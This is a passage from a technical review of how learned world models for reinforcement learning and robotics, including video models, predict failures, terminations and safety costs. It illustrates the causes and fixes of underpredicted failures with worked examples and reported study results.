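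World models from 2026 still use survival weights. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026) multiplies its training losses by the product of the discount and the predicted continuation probabilities. The Flappy Bird planner from Li and colleagues scores each sequence of 40 actions by

J = Σ S_k (1 + q_k),

where q_k is the predicted reward at step k, clipped to lie between 0 and 1. With this score, the bird passed 100 pipes in all ten test games.

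When this formula is used for costs, the weight at step k should be S_{k−1}, the probability of reaching that step, instead of S_k. S_k already includes the chance of dying at step k, so the bird earns no bonus for a step on which it dies. With the same weight on costs, the cost of a fall that the model predicts with certainty would be multiplied by zero.

In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (Nijjer, 2026), agents learned a series of small gridworld tasks and rehearsed the old ones by imitating the highest-scoring quarter of their imagined trajectories. In a task with lava, real episodes lasted about 10 steps but imagined trajectories ran for 15, and the first scoring rule kept counting after the imagined episode had ended. As a result, the agent walked into the lava in 10–38% of the trajectories it imitated.

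Weighting the rewards by survival then caused the opposite problem in longer tasks, where termination meant success. The weight suppressed the reward for reaching the goal, while trajectories that wandered kept an optimistic estimate of the reward still to come. This almost perfectly reversed the ranking. Nijjer fixed both problems by weighting each reward by the probability of reaching that step and by ranking trajectories that had earned a reward above all others. The new rule ranked the test trajectories perfectly, though only the first change is relevant to estimating cost.

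Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, deal with endings that can be either good or bad. They look for starting conditions in which a trained agent fails, using a parking task, a walking humanoid and a car on random tracks. One head gives the probability d_t that the episode ends at step t. Another, trained only on the last step of each episode, gives the probability f_t that such an ending is a failure. The risk score for a rollout is

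Σ S_{t−1} d_t f_t,

with any survival probability left at the end assigned to the last step. They average this score over several rollouts. Using two heads solves the problem of a single flag for falls and reached goals, provided that the log records the outcome of each episode.

The weighting improved the ranking. Xu and colleagues measured ranking quality by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. In the driving task, where 11.5% of episodes failed, the weighted rule scored 0.393, compared with 0.155 for the average of f_t over all steps, 0.217 for the highest f_t, and 0.150 for the f_t at the last step. With one rollout instead of several, the weighted rule's score fell to 0.283. The difference was smaller in the humanoid task, where the weighted rule scored 0.210 and the best alternative scored 0.191.

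However, these results measure discrimination, not calibration. Xu and colleagues note that the imagined car sometimes keeps driving after the real one crashes. This pushes the failure scores towards zero but can leave their order intact. The error matters little for their purpose, because they use the scores only to choose which cases to run in a full simulator. Treating the scores as crash probabilities would underestimate the risk.

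A model may be too inaccurate for a safety estimate even if its developers check its termination rate. In experiments on the Atari game Boxing, Li and colleagues calibrated the termination head and accepted it if its average predicted rate was between a quarter and four times the observed rate. That tolerance is probably fine for training a policy on 20-step rollouts, but for the walking robot, the same range of hazards would give a risk of 2.5% to 33% per episode.

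### What short rollouts leave out

Most of these systems simulate only a small part of an episode, 15 or 16 steps for Dreamer. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* gives two reasons for planning over short horizons: long plans take a lot of computation, and an accurate model is hard to obtain. A learned value function estimates the reward after the rollout ends.

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) examines a single TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 simulated tasks. The model's rollouts stay accurate for a long time in simple tasks, such as swinging a pendulum, but lose accuracy within a few steps for the walker and hopper robots. Rollout accuracy does not correlate with reward across the tasks, so a policy's good performance is not evidence that its model can simulate a whole episode.

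Short rollouts miss failures that develop slowly. Suppose a new policy makes Hopper lean half a degree further forward at every step. It passes the limit of about 11 degrees after 23 steps, so every real episode ends in a fall. Suppose also that the behaviour policy kept the torso within 5 degrees of upright. A five-step rollout that starts from a logged state can then reach at most 7.5 degrees, so no rollout will contain a fall. The five-step risk is therefore zero, and neither running more rollouts nor scaling that risk up to a whole episode will help.

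Xu and colleagues tested shorter rollouts. In the driving task, the score fell from 0.393 with full rollouts to 0.293 at half the length, 0.154 at a quarter, and 0.111 with a single step, which is no better than a random ranking. Some of this drop may come from the scoring rule. A rollout that stops early assigns its remaining survival probability to the last f_t, and the head that predicts f_t was trained only on the final steps of real episodes. In the humanoid task, a simple classifier using only the starting conditions scored 0.205, nearly as well as the full rollouts, yet half-length rollouts scored just 0.115. The starting conditions contained most of the information needed to predict a fall, so the short rollouts must have lost it in the scoring.

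A rollout can also start too late to include some of the relevant history. In Tennenholtz and colleagues' experiments, the chance that a human stops the episode depends on the costs accumulated over a window of recent steps. In the earlier example of careless manoeuvres, a five-step rollout that counts from zero puts the chance of a stop at 13% at most, even if two more manoeuvres just before it raise the true chance to 52%. The simulator therefore needs the preceding steps from the log as well as the starting state.

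Longer rollouts bring back the problem of model error. Li and colleagues describe a Flappy Bird collision in which the termination heads of three models all gave a probability of death of at least 0.99 when given the real image just before impact. When the models had to predict the six steps leading up to impact, the probability was still 0.97 for the main model but only 0.07 and 0.05 for the other two. A rollout can show a slow failure directly only if it lasts as long as the failure takes to develop, and for a walking robot that may be longer than the model stays accurate. The usual alternative is a learned estimate of the cost beyond the rollout, but this estimate also depends on the log for information about distant failures.

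## Why do learned models predict too few failures?

A common explanation is that failures are so rare that a model learns to ignore them. The mathematics of fitting probabilities doesn't support this. Take logistic regression, which gives each logged step i the hazard

p_i = σ(b + w · x_i),

where x_i holds the inputs (the state and action), w holds their weights, and the intercept b is a constant added to every score. Maximum-likelihood fitting minimises the usual loss L, and its derivative with respect to the intercept is

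∂L/∂b = Σ (p_i − y_i),

where y_i is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. At the minimum this derivative is zero, so the predicted hazards add up to exactly the number of falls. For the walking robot they add up to 952, and the average prediction equals the base rate of 0.1%. The result requires that no penalty pulls the intercept towards zero. It also holds for a neural network with a constant term in its last layer, provided that training reaches a minimum of the loss.

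Imbalance alone therefore doesn't make the average prediction too low on the training data, and the average should be roughly right on new episodes from the same behaviour policy. But simulated robots often fall far less than real ones, for at least six reasons. Several would remain even if the log were much larger.

### Thresholds above the highest risk

Suppose the walking robot stumbles on 0.4% of its steps and has a hazard of 0.2 on those steps and 0.0002 on all others. The average hazard is still 0.001. The log then contains about 3,800 stumbles, which account for about 760 of the 952 falls.

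Even if a predictor has learned both hazards exactly, its predicted probability never reaches a threshold of 0.5, so no rollout ends in a fall. More data would not help, because four out of five stumbles do not lead to a fall.

Lowering the threshold helps only partly. Campa and colleagues choose a cutoff that matches the log's termination rate, which gives the right number of terminations in data that resembles the log. But any risk above the cutoff becomes a certain termination, and any risk below it becomes zero. If the risk of falling is above the cutoff for severe stumbles and below it for mild ones, a target policy with ten times as many mild stumbles will look no more dangerous than the policy that produced the log.

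### Regularisation and early stopping

The derivative with respect to a weight works like the one for the intercept. If an input x equals 1 during a stumble and 0 otherwise, fitting its weight without a penalty makes the predicted falls during stumbles add up to the real number. Regularisation, which penalises large weights to prevent overfitting, breaks this equality. Adding (λ/2)w² to the average loss per step changes the condition at the minimum to

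average of (y_i − p_i) x_i = λw.

The right-hand side is positive whenever stumbles raise the hazard, so the model predicts too few falls during stumbles. Because stumbles are rare, even a tiny λ can make this error large. With λ = 0.0002, the predicted hazard during a stumble drops from 20% to 2.7%, while the hazard on ordinary steps rises from 0.02% to 0.09%. The average over the log is still 0.1%, so checking the average would not reveal the error.

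The error appears when a policy stumbles more often. If stumbles make up 4% of the target policy's steps, its true risk of falling within 100 steps is 56%, but the flattened model gives 18%. (Rescaling the input so that its typical variation is 1 would weaken the penalty's effect in this example.)

Stopping training early can have a similar effect, because networks usually start with small weights and nearly uniform predictions, and learn the high-risk regions only as training continues. A random batch of 256 steps from the walking robot's log has a 77% chance of containing no falls. Learning the stumbles perfectly roughly halves the average termination loss, from 0.0079 to 0.0039. But if predicting the next state contributes 1 or more to the total loss, a developer who stops training when the total levels off can easily overlook an improvement of 0.004.

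A small target can also have too little influence on the loss throughout training. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, studied MBPO, a popular method that trains one network to predict both the next state and the reward. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand, the data contained rewards well above zero, but the predicted rewards clustered near zero because the state variables had a much larger scale and dominated the loss. Rescaling the targets to have similar spreads brought the reward error close to zero.

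The rewards in that experiment were small but not rare. The same arithmetic still applies to a cost signal that a network learns by squared error alongside the state. A cost that equals 1 on 0.1% of steps has a variance of about 0.001. If the network also predicts ten state variables with a variance of 1 each, the squared error from always predicting zero cost is only about 0.01% of the squared error from always predicting each state variable's mean. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also found that variants of MBPO designed to rely less on uncertain predictions still had the problem.

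### Falls missing from the dynamics data

A dynamics model may never predict a fallen robot because its developers removed the falls from its training data. For example, Campa and colleagues leave out D4RL's terminal rows, which wrongly show toppling robots back on their feet.

Removing terminal rows from the training data creates a survivorship problem. Suppose ten robots each have a torso height of 0.72 metres. Six sink to 0.68 metres, below Hopper's limit of 0.7, and four recover to 0.74. The six falls are terminal rows, so the training data contain only the four recoveries. A dynamics model fitted to this data will predict a recovery every time, and even an exact termination rule applied to its output will never detect a fall.

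The damage may be smaller if the state includes velocities. The sinking robots were probably moving downwards faster, and a model that predicts the change in height, as Campa and colleagues' does, can continue that motion below the limit. But it has to extrapolate, since no row in its training data ends below 0.7 metres. If the log has kept the true final observation, there is no need to drop the row.

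Some logs contain no falls. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines a learned simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and several versions rebuilt from 10,000 rows of recorded walking that included no falls. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on held-out recordings. Policies trained in them seemed safe, with at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes ending in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes in a physics simulator.

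The audit also tested fall prediction separately from the errors that build up over a long rollout. When the rebuilt simulators were given the true history up to a point within 0.2 seconds of a real fall, they predicted the fall in 0–12% of cases. The original released simulator missed all eight of its own policy's falls in this test.

A model trained on a log without falls can also predict too many falls. A simulator rebuilt with five prediction heads on the same data predicted a fall in every episode by about step 17. When every label is zero, the best-fitting constant hazard on the logged states is zero, but the labels do little to constrain the model's output on other states. The single-network results are therefore good evidence that a model can miss almost every fall, but not that a lack of examples always makes it predict too few.

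Another option is to collect the missing failures on purpose. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) trains a world model for robot manipulation on demonstrations of both the task and failures. The model has a head that predicts constraint violations over the next few steps. The added demonstrations give this head failures to learn from, but the share of failures in the data depends on how many demonstrations of each kind someone chose to record.

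### Averages that never fall

A dynamics model can also lose failures that are in its training data. Suppose that after a certain step a robot's torso is at 0.9 metres with probability 0.9 and at 0.5 metres with probability 0.1. A network trained to minimise squared error learns the average,

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 metres.

With a limit of 0.7 metres, a 10% risk of falling has become zero. Nor does any real robot end up at 0.86 metres.

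Many dynamics models predict a spread as well as an average, usually as a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and a rollout draws the next state from it. In this example the best-fitting curve has a standard deviation of 0.12 metres and puts 9% of its probability below the limit, which is nearly right, but only because the fall is fairly common. If the fall has a probability of 1%, the average is 0.896 metres, the standard deviation is 0.04 metres, and the curve puts less than one millionth of its probability below the limit. A model that can represent two separate outcomes, such as a mixture of two curves, would avoid this underestimate.

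Campa and colleagues use such mixtures for actions, because a robot in mid-fall can recover in several ways and their average may not work. For the next state, they average the outputs of several networks. They justify this by noting that D4RL's simulators are nearly deterministic, so the same state and action almost always lead to the same result. Averaging is reasonable for a simulator whose log records every position and velocity, but much less safe for a real robot, where the recorded state may omit a loose stone or a slippery patch and the same recorded state can be followed by either a step or a fall.

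Park and Lee instead pick one of five networks at random for each step of a rollout. Suppose one network predicts a height of 0.5 metres, which counts as a fall, and the other four predict 0.9. Averaging gives 0.82 and no fall, while a random pick gives a fall 20% of the time. This keeps some of the predicted falls, but the 20% reflects how much the networks disagree, and the real frequency of falls could be quite different.

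Choosing the most likely outcome has a similar effect to averaging. The text world model in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* produces a single best guess at the next observation, so it will normally leave out an ending with a 30% chance. This may explain some of the endings it misses.

### Real states in training, simulated states in use

Heads usually train on states from real observations but are then applied to states the dynamics model produces. Campa and colleagues call this a "train–sample mismatch" and point out that a chain of models can make errors even when each model is accurate on real data.

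For example, suppose a termination head detects falls from the torso's downward speed, and predicts a fall with a probability of 50% at 1.5 metres per second and 90% at 2 metres per second. Real falling robots in the log reach about 2 metres per second. If the dynamics model smooths out sudden movements and the simulated robot reaches only 1 metre per second, the head predicts a fall with a probability of 10% on the same logistic curve, even though the simulated robot may be falling in every other respect.

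Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, measured such a gap in a simulated lunar lander. They had two people fly 872 episodes, deliberately including crashes and near misses, and trained world models on the recordings. During training, the model updates its latent state with each real observation before the reward head predicts the reward. When the model received the observation of a logged crash, which has a reward of −100, the head predicted about −80. When the model had to simulate the same crash from 25 steps earlier, the head predicted only −7 to −10 in all eight training runs.

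Some of that shrinkage could be legitimate. The model may not be able to tell exactly when a crash will happen twenty-five steps ahead. If the crash were certain but equally likely at any of ten steps, the correct prediction would be −10 at each. Adding up the predicted penalties around the time of the crash would show how much of the risk had disappeared. Still, Smolyanskiy and Shock report that rollouts barely reproduce the crashes and landings, so their planner relies mainly on the small rewards given at every step.

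The experiment also shows that a good policy is weak evidence that the world model predicts failures well. A policy trained entirely inside one of the world models averaged 189.5 points on 100 new episodes, about the same as one trained directly in the real task with 65 times as much data. Five of its episodes scored below −100, compared with one for the other policy, but these counts are too small to show that it was more dangerous. Crash predictions were also weak both in runs where planning worked well and in runs where it collapsed.

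Crashes were common in these recordings by design, so a shortage of failed episodes can't be the whole explanation. Two of the three Flappy Bird models described earlier had the same problem. Training the heads on simulated states as well would address the mismatch between recorded and simulated states, but only if each simulated state stays close enough to the recorded episode for its label to still be correct.

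### Actions missing from the log

A log normally shows what happened after only one action in each situation. Suppose the walking robot approached an icy patch 500 times, slowed down every time and never fell. One model predicts that the ice is safe at any speed, while another predicts that running on it causes a fall 90% of the time. Both give the same probabilities for every logged step, so they have the same loss, and these approaches don't favour the correct model. A model might learn the danger from slips elsewhere in the log. Otherwise, its prediction for a target policy that runs across the ice depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

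In Park and Lee's medium-sized mazes, some places are very close together but separated by a wall. All the learned dynamics models predicted that the robot could walk through the wall, and the planned routes went straight through it. On their hopping and walking robots, scores often rose high during training and then suddenly dropped to zero, mainly because the models sometimes missed a fall and predicted that the robot would keep walking. Those experiments used the true termination rule, so the error had to come from the predicted states.

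Training a policy inside the model makes this problem worse because, as Wang and colleagues note, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. If a hundred possible actions are all dangerous and the model wrongly rates one of them as safe, training will tend to find that one. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* found that the recordings covered 21 velocity commands and that only 12.8% of the commands used in policy training were close to any of them, which makes such errors likely to be exploited. An estimate for a policy trained elsewhere is less affected by this selection, but it can still be wrong if that policy takes actions missing from the log.

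The direct remedy is to try the actions that the policy didn't choose. In one test, *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* used 48,000 transitions from a text game, 44% of which came from actions that the policy had considered but not chosen. This was possible because a program can copy the game and try each action from the same point, whereas nobody can return a real robot to exactly the same state after it stumbles.

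### Replacing the true rule with a learned one

Park and Lee's maze experiment, mentioned earlier, gives the clearest comparison between a given termination rule and a learned one. It tested their method, LEQ, on the AntMaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. The scores are the percentage of trials in which the robot reached the goal, averaged over five training runs.

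| Maze | Dataset | True rule | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | standard | 94.4 | 66.8 |
| U-shaped | diverse | 71.0 | 44.0 |
| Medium | play | 50.2 | 54.0 |
| Medium | diverse | 46.2 | 2.0 |
| Large | play | 58.6 | 29.4 |
| Large | diverse | 60.2 | 0.0 |
| Ultra | play | 25.8 | 15.6 |
| Ultra | diverse | 55.8 | 20.8 |

The average score halved. The combined score fell by 71% on the "diverse" datasets and by 28% on the other four. Park and Lee explain that the diverse datasets contain few termination signals because the robot was walking to randomly selected goals during data collection. The larger drop on these datasets supports the view that rare terminations are harder to learn. The only increase, in the medium maze, is far smaller than the variation between training runs.

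But these endings are reached goals, so the experiment doesn't measure missed failures. It also doesn't show that the network predicted too few endings, because the scores are consistent with missed endings, false endings, or both. The robot receives a reward of −1 per step until the episode ends. If the network misses the goal, the simulated robot keeps losing points after it arrives, so it gains nothing by going there. A false ending could do just as much harm. With the discount factor of 0.997 that Park and Lee use, reaching the real goal 300 steps away gives a return of about −198, while reaching a spot 20 steps away where the network wrongly predicts an ending gives about −19. The policy would learn to walk to that spot and stop.

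The "true" rule is also slightly approximate, because the goal moves a little at every reset and the rule uses a fixed circle around its average position. And since policy training exploits a network's errors, the same network might cause fewer problems when estimating the safety of a fixed policy. The ablation does show that methods tested with the true rule can perform far worse without it, so their published scores are weak evidence of how well they would work with a learned rule.

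The ScienceWorld results mentioned earlier give a more direct count of missed endings. The best world model in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* predicted about three quarters of episode endings, although it predicted 84–86% of all observations exactly. It also recognised 99% of the commands that the environment would reject. Overall accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how well it predicted endings. Some indirect evidence suggests that false alarms were uncommon. When the model predicted that just one of two actions with different final outcomes would end the episode, the action it preferred was the better one 95% of the time.

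A model can quickly learn to recognise endings when they are frequent. In Nijjer's gridworld tasks, episodes lasted about 10 steps, so roughly one step in ten was an ending, a hundred times the walking robot's rate. From the earliest saved version, the world model scored between 0.95 and 1.0 (1 is perfect) at telling endings from other steps, though this score does not measure calibration.

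## Do video world models of robots foresee failures?

The largest learned simulators for robots are video models, which predict the images a robot's cameras will record. Three studies from 2026 tested whether these models predict failures. Many models generated videos of success when given actions that lead to failure. Even models that underestimated how well policies perform were poor at showing which conditions make a policy fail. Retraining on failures helps, but it can also cause more false alarms.

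### How a video model judges a policy

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict future images from the current image and a sequence of planned robot poses. The policy and the video model take turns for eight seconds, as in the rollouts described earlier. A person then watches the video and marks it a success or a failure.

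The viewer of the generated video judges whether a constraint was violated or the episode ended, which cost and termination heads would otherwise predict. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) replaces the viewer with a vision-language model that scores task progress.

Both groups found that simulated success rates track real ones across policies. The Gemini Robotics Team's model ranked eight policies accurately, although its predicted success rates were too low, and Jeon and Ye report a correlation of 0.989 with real-world results. But a model whose success rates correlate highly with real ones can still predict the wrong number of failures. If three policies succeed in 50%, 70% and 90% of real trials and a model predicts 80%, 88% and 96%, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the model predicts only 40% as many failures as occur.

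Video world models of robots can be expected to miss failures because most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, which people record to teach a task. In such data a cup nearly always rises when the gripper closes, so a model can predict well from the first image alone and make little use of the exact movement. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a log shows only one action in each situation, as with the icy patch earlier, a simple predictor of success can ignore the action and fit the data as well as one that uses it.

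Pairs of examples remove this ambiguity. Suppose the same situation appears twice, once with an action that succeeds and once with an action that fails. A predictor that ignores the action can do no better than give each a 50% chance of success, which results in a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69) per example, while one that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero.

### Failed tasks and safety violations

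Task failures and safety violations can occur separately. A robot may miss a cup and leave it on the table without harming anything, or it may hit and injure someone's hand while successfully putting the cup away. *JailWAM* (2026) points out that success rates in robot benchmarks overlook collisions and violent oscillations when the task ends normally.

The Gemini Robotics Team therefore tested safety separately, using generated hazardous scenes. In one example, the robot was asked to pick up "the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to handle. The simulator exposed potentially unsafe behaviour that the team then reproduced on a real robot. This is a useful way to find hazards, but the examples don't show how often such hazards would occur.

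The three studies below measure failed tasks, but whether a model's predictions change when the actions change also matters for safety. A model that shows a cup rising after the gripper has missed it may also show a clear path when the arm is about to hit something. The studies' percentages can't be applied to safety, because a model could predict missed grasps well and collisions badly, or the reverse.

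### Altering successful actions

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, start with a recorded action sequence that succeeds. They keep the first image and alter the actions in one of six ways:

- **Weak grip** halves the hand's commands from 40% of the way through the sequence.
- **Premature release** cuts them to 2% of their value while the robot carries the object.
- **Carry slip** runs the hand's commands a quarter of the sequence too early, so the hand opens before the arm arrives.
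- **Contact oscillation** shakes both arms during the grasp.
- **Wrist tilt** turns the wrist joints by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees.
- **Overshoot** multiplies the arm's commands by 1.3 as it approaches the object.

Models that take text instead of motor commands receive a description of the same fault, such as a grip of only 0.1 newtons. Each model generates one video from the original actions and one from the altered actions. A vision-language model compares the two videos at seven points near the end. If the object's situation looks the same at four or more of those points, the prediction counts as optimistic.

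Optimism, the share of true failures that a model predicts as successes, ranged from 13% to 87% across 12 model configurations. Further training on one robot's data raised the smaller DreamDojo model's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92%, but it also raised the model's optimism from 51% to 77%. The larger version's optimism stayed at 87%. This fits the idea that training on successes strengthens a model's tendency to predict the expected ending, although the evidence is thin. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/39, so each probably rests on about 39 pairs of videos.

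The measure is also closer to measuring insensitivity than optimism. Before the extra training, the larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, so many of its "optimistic" pairs probably show the same failure twice.

Another weakness is that Yang and colleagues assumed that all the altered actions would fail, without executing any of them. Xu and colleagues later ran the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, at five strengths, and 1,196 of the 1,680 altered sequences still succeeded. Even at the greatest strength, only 47% failed. Their robot and tasks were different, so MiraBench's alterations may cause failure far more often. Still, some of the predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic could be correct.

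### Running the whole policy

MiraBench fixes the actions in advance, but a policy under evaluation reacts to what the video model generates. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies from the same starting images in video models and in a reference environment, which was either a physics simulator (RoboTwin or LIBERO) or a real humanoid robot. Before these runs, they fine-tuned each of seven video models for 60,000 steps on expert data. Vision-language models and human experts labelled the outcomes, and the experts also labelled the type and stage of each failure.

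On RoboTwin, the experts separated planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from execution failures, such as dropping the right one. The models' estimates of how often each type occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Rerunning the simulator gave an error of 6 points, so chance explains little of the models' error.

The models did even worse at predicting where in a task each policy fails. For the model that best tracked success rates, the correlation with the simulator across policies was 0.60 for success but only 0.05 for the frequency of failure at each stage. Between two runs of the simulator, these correlations were 0.94 and 0.90. In the simulator, one policy that had to arrange blocks by size failed while grasping the small block in 66% of episodes and while placing a block in 16%, but in DreamDojo's predictions, these figures were 6% and 46%. The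 stage can matter a great deal for safety, since a glass may break if the robot drops it but stays on the table if the robot never picks it up.

In the third test, Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes in a scene that turn success into failure. They moved, turned or resized one object in steps and ran the policy ten times at each setting. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured both rates again with fresh runs so that luck in the first runs wouldn't exaggerate the differences.

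On RoboTwin, the video models understated the change in success rate in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). In one example, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced success from 100% to 0%. Two models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted that success would rise. The comparisons are not independent, because all seven models were tested on the same 60 pairs. When success really falls from 100% to 0%, a model can only match or understate the change, so the 95.2% figure partly reflects the choice of such abrupt changes. The errors in direction are stronger evidence of poor prediction, since even the best model for each kind of change got the direction right only 69% of the time for position, 59% for rotation and 76% for size.

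Training on expert data doesn't always make these models too optimistic. In one LIBERO task, the three policies failed to grasp a tin of soup in 18% to 36% of episodes in the reference simulator, but DreamDojo predicted this failure in at least 98%. In another, turning a book by 10 degrees cut a policy's success from 100% to 70%, while three models predicted 0% at both angles. One plausible reason for the pessimism is that a slightly wrong image leads the policy to a slightly wrong action, which makes the next image worse, until the policy fails in a way that it never would in the reference simulator. Such a pessimistic model is still a poor guide to safety, because it doesn't show which conditions are dangerous.

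### Repairing a model with altered demonstrations

Xu and colleagues tried to repair released models without changing their design or training loss. They call the method CureWM, and its main test uses Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a value for how likely the task is to succeed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a successful demonstration and alter its actions from some point onwards, using MiraBench's six faults at several strengths. The actions before that point stay the same.
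2. Execute the altered sequence from the original starting state, in a simulator or on a robot.
3. Label the result as a success or a failure according to what happened.
4. Retrain the model on its original data plus both the failed and the successful altered runs. A failure gets a target value of 0, while a success keeps its usual target.

The altered runs are counterfactual data because they show what would have happened if the robot had acted differently in the same situation. For the main model, this procedure added 242 failures and 580 successes to 2,000 original records. Those records already included 300 failed attempts by a policy, so the model's optimism can't be due to a complete lack of failures in the data. When the model was trained on those 300 failures more often, its optimism was almost unchanged, at 78%.

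The tests cover four groups of LIBERO tasks, but the counterfactual training data came only from LIBERO-Goal. The LIBERO-Goal test set held 484 failures and 1,196 successes from altered demonstrations not used to make the counterfactual training data. A failure counts towards optimism if its predicted value is above 0.5, and a success counts as a false alarm if its value is 0.5 or less. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, so an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the table, "before" means the same model after an equal amount of further training on the original data alone.

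| Tasks | Optimism, before → after | AUROC, before → after | False alarms, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31% → 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36% → 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the repaired model caught about 239 more failures and raised about 84 more false alarms. That model was the best of four repaired models, whose optimism averaged 38%. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips but did not improve for overshoots or oscillations. For tilted wrists, AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms also rose, from 35% to 68%.

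Most of the original demonstrations behind the test set were also in the models' ordinary training data, so the test is less independent than it appears from the split. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from completely new demonstrations, of which there were three. Optimism on those failures fell from 28% to 11%, but three demonstrations are too few to show how well the repair works on new material.

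### Why lower optimism can be misleading

The LIBERO-10 results show why optimism is a poor measure on its own. The model gave only 2.5% of failures a value above 0.5, but it also gave 99.4% of successes a value of 0.5 or less. A model that outputs 0 for every action would have no optimism, but it could not tell good actions from bad ones.

The threshold may be part of the problem. Training discounts the value of a success by 1% for each remaining step, so a robot that is certain to succeed in 100 steps should get a value of about 0.37. LIBERO-10 has long tasks, so many of its low values could be right. But the model's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.493 on these tasks, so the model couldn't distinguish successes from failures.

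Wrong labels can also make a model look better on its training failures than it is on new ones. Xu and colleagues trained another version with every altered run labelled as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the training failures, this version was less optimistic than the model repaired with correct labels (10% against 17%), but on new failures it was much more optimistic (58% against 30%). It also gave successful actions an average value of only 0.15. Step 3 matters because most of MiraBench's alterations left the task achievable in this simulator, so assuming that every altered sequence fails would have mislabelled most of the data.

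The false alarms also matter more for a policy that rarely fails than for this test set, where 29% of the sequences failed. When Xu and colleagues ran the released policy for 8,000 episodes on LIBERO-Goal, it failed in 238 of them, or 3%. If the repaired model's error rates applied to those episodes, it would flag about 166 of the failures and 2,950 of the successes, and counting the flags would put the failure rate at 39%.

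### Counterfactual failures and ordinary failures

Collecting a policy's own failures would be simpler than altering demonstrations, so Xu and colleagues compared the two. They matched 140 of the 238 policy failures, task by task, with 140 counterfactual failures. They then trained one model with each set for 7,500 steps, using the same original data and the same 580 successful altered runs for both. The main outcome was the gap between the average values each model gave to successful and failing actions in the LIBERO-Goal test.

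The gap between the average values for successful and failing actions was 0.124 with counterfactual failures and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. The policy's own failures reduced optimism from 79% to 67%, but mainly by lowering predictions for both kinds of action. The average value fell from 0.594 to 0.545 for failing actions and from 0.597 to 0.559 for successful ones. With counterfactual failures, it fell from 0.594 to 0.463 for failing actions but only from 0.597 to 0.587 for successful ones.

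A likely explanation is that each altered run begins exactly like a success, so the difference in outcome must come from the later actions. None of the 140 policy failures started with the same action as a matching success. But the comparison favours counterfactual data, because all the failures in the test came from the same six kinds of alteration used in training. When Xu and colleagues left one kind out of training, the improvement partly carried over to weak grips and early releases, while results for tilted wrists were mixed. Evaluating a new policy requires predicting that policy's own failures, and counterfactual data might have a much smaller advantage there.

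### Tests on a real arm and effects on control

Xu and colleagues also repaired Ctrl-World, a video model, for a real robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down. They trained it on 90 failed and 24 successful altered runs, plus 31 ordinary successes, and compared it with a model trained only on the ordinary successes. They counted a prediction as optimistic if its final images were closer to those of the recorded success than to those of the recorded failure.

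In two tests with 15 failing sequences each, the model wrongly predicted success in 27 of the 30 sequences before the repair and 10 after it, according to an image measure. Three people who watched videos from the first test, without knowing which model had made them, judged that 8 of the 15 failing sequences looked successful before the repair and none did afterwards. The image measure gave 13 and 6 for the same test. The improvement therefore seems real, although the image measure overstates how often the model wrongly predicts success. The samples are small, and the repaired model saw far more varied data than the comparison model. Repairing the model for the cup also didn't help it predict failures when the arm picked up a cube.

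Better prediction has not yet led to better control. On LIBERO, the robot's average success rate was 96.8% with ordinary further training and 96.6% with the repair. In simulated kitchen tasks, retraining on failed grasps reduced success at opening a drawer from 28 to 17 out of 30 attempts, though longer training recovered most of the loss. Using the predicted values to choose the best of several candidate actions gave no clear benefit either. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the repaired models rank policies more accurately, which would be more relevant to evaluation.

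The method also requires someone to carry out the failures, which is acceptable for a dropped cup but not for a collision with a person. Where a physics simulator exists, it can replace the real robot. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids carrying out failures. It alters recorded movements, uses a video model to generate the results, and scores the videos with a second model trained on human reports of defects, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it. Further training the video model with these scores reduced the share of videos with interaction defects from 48% to 6% in a test with 160 altered movements.

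This removes impossible videos, but a plausible video can still show the wrong outcome. If the commanded movement would miss the cup by a centimetre but the video shows a perfect grasp, a judge who sees only the video can't detect the error. The existing model GE-Sim 2.0 had interaction defects in only 7.5% of its videos in the same test. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' RoboTwin experiments, a version of GE-Sim was fine-tuned for that simulator, and the differences it predicted in where policies fail did not correlate with the true differences.

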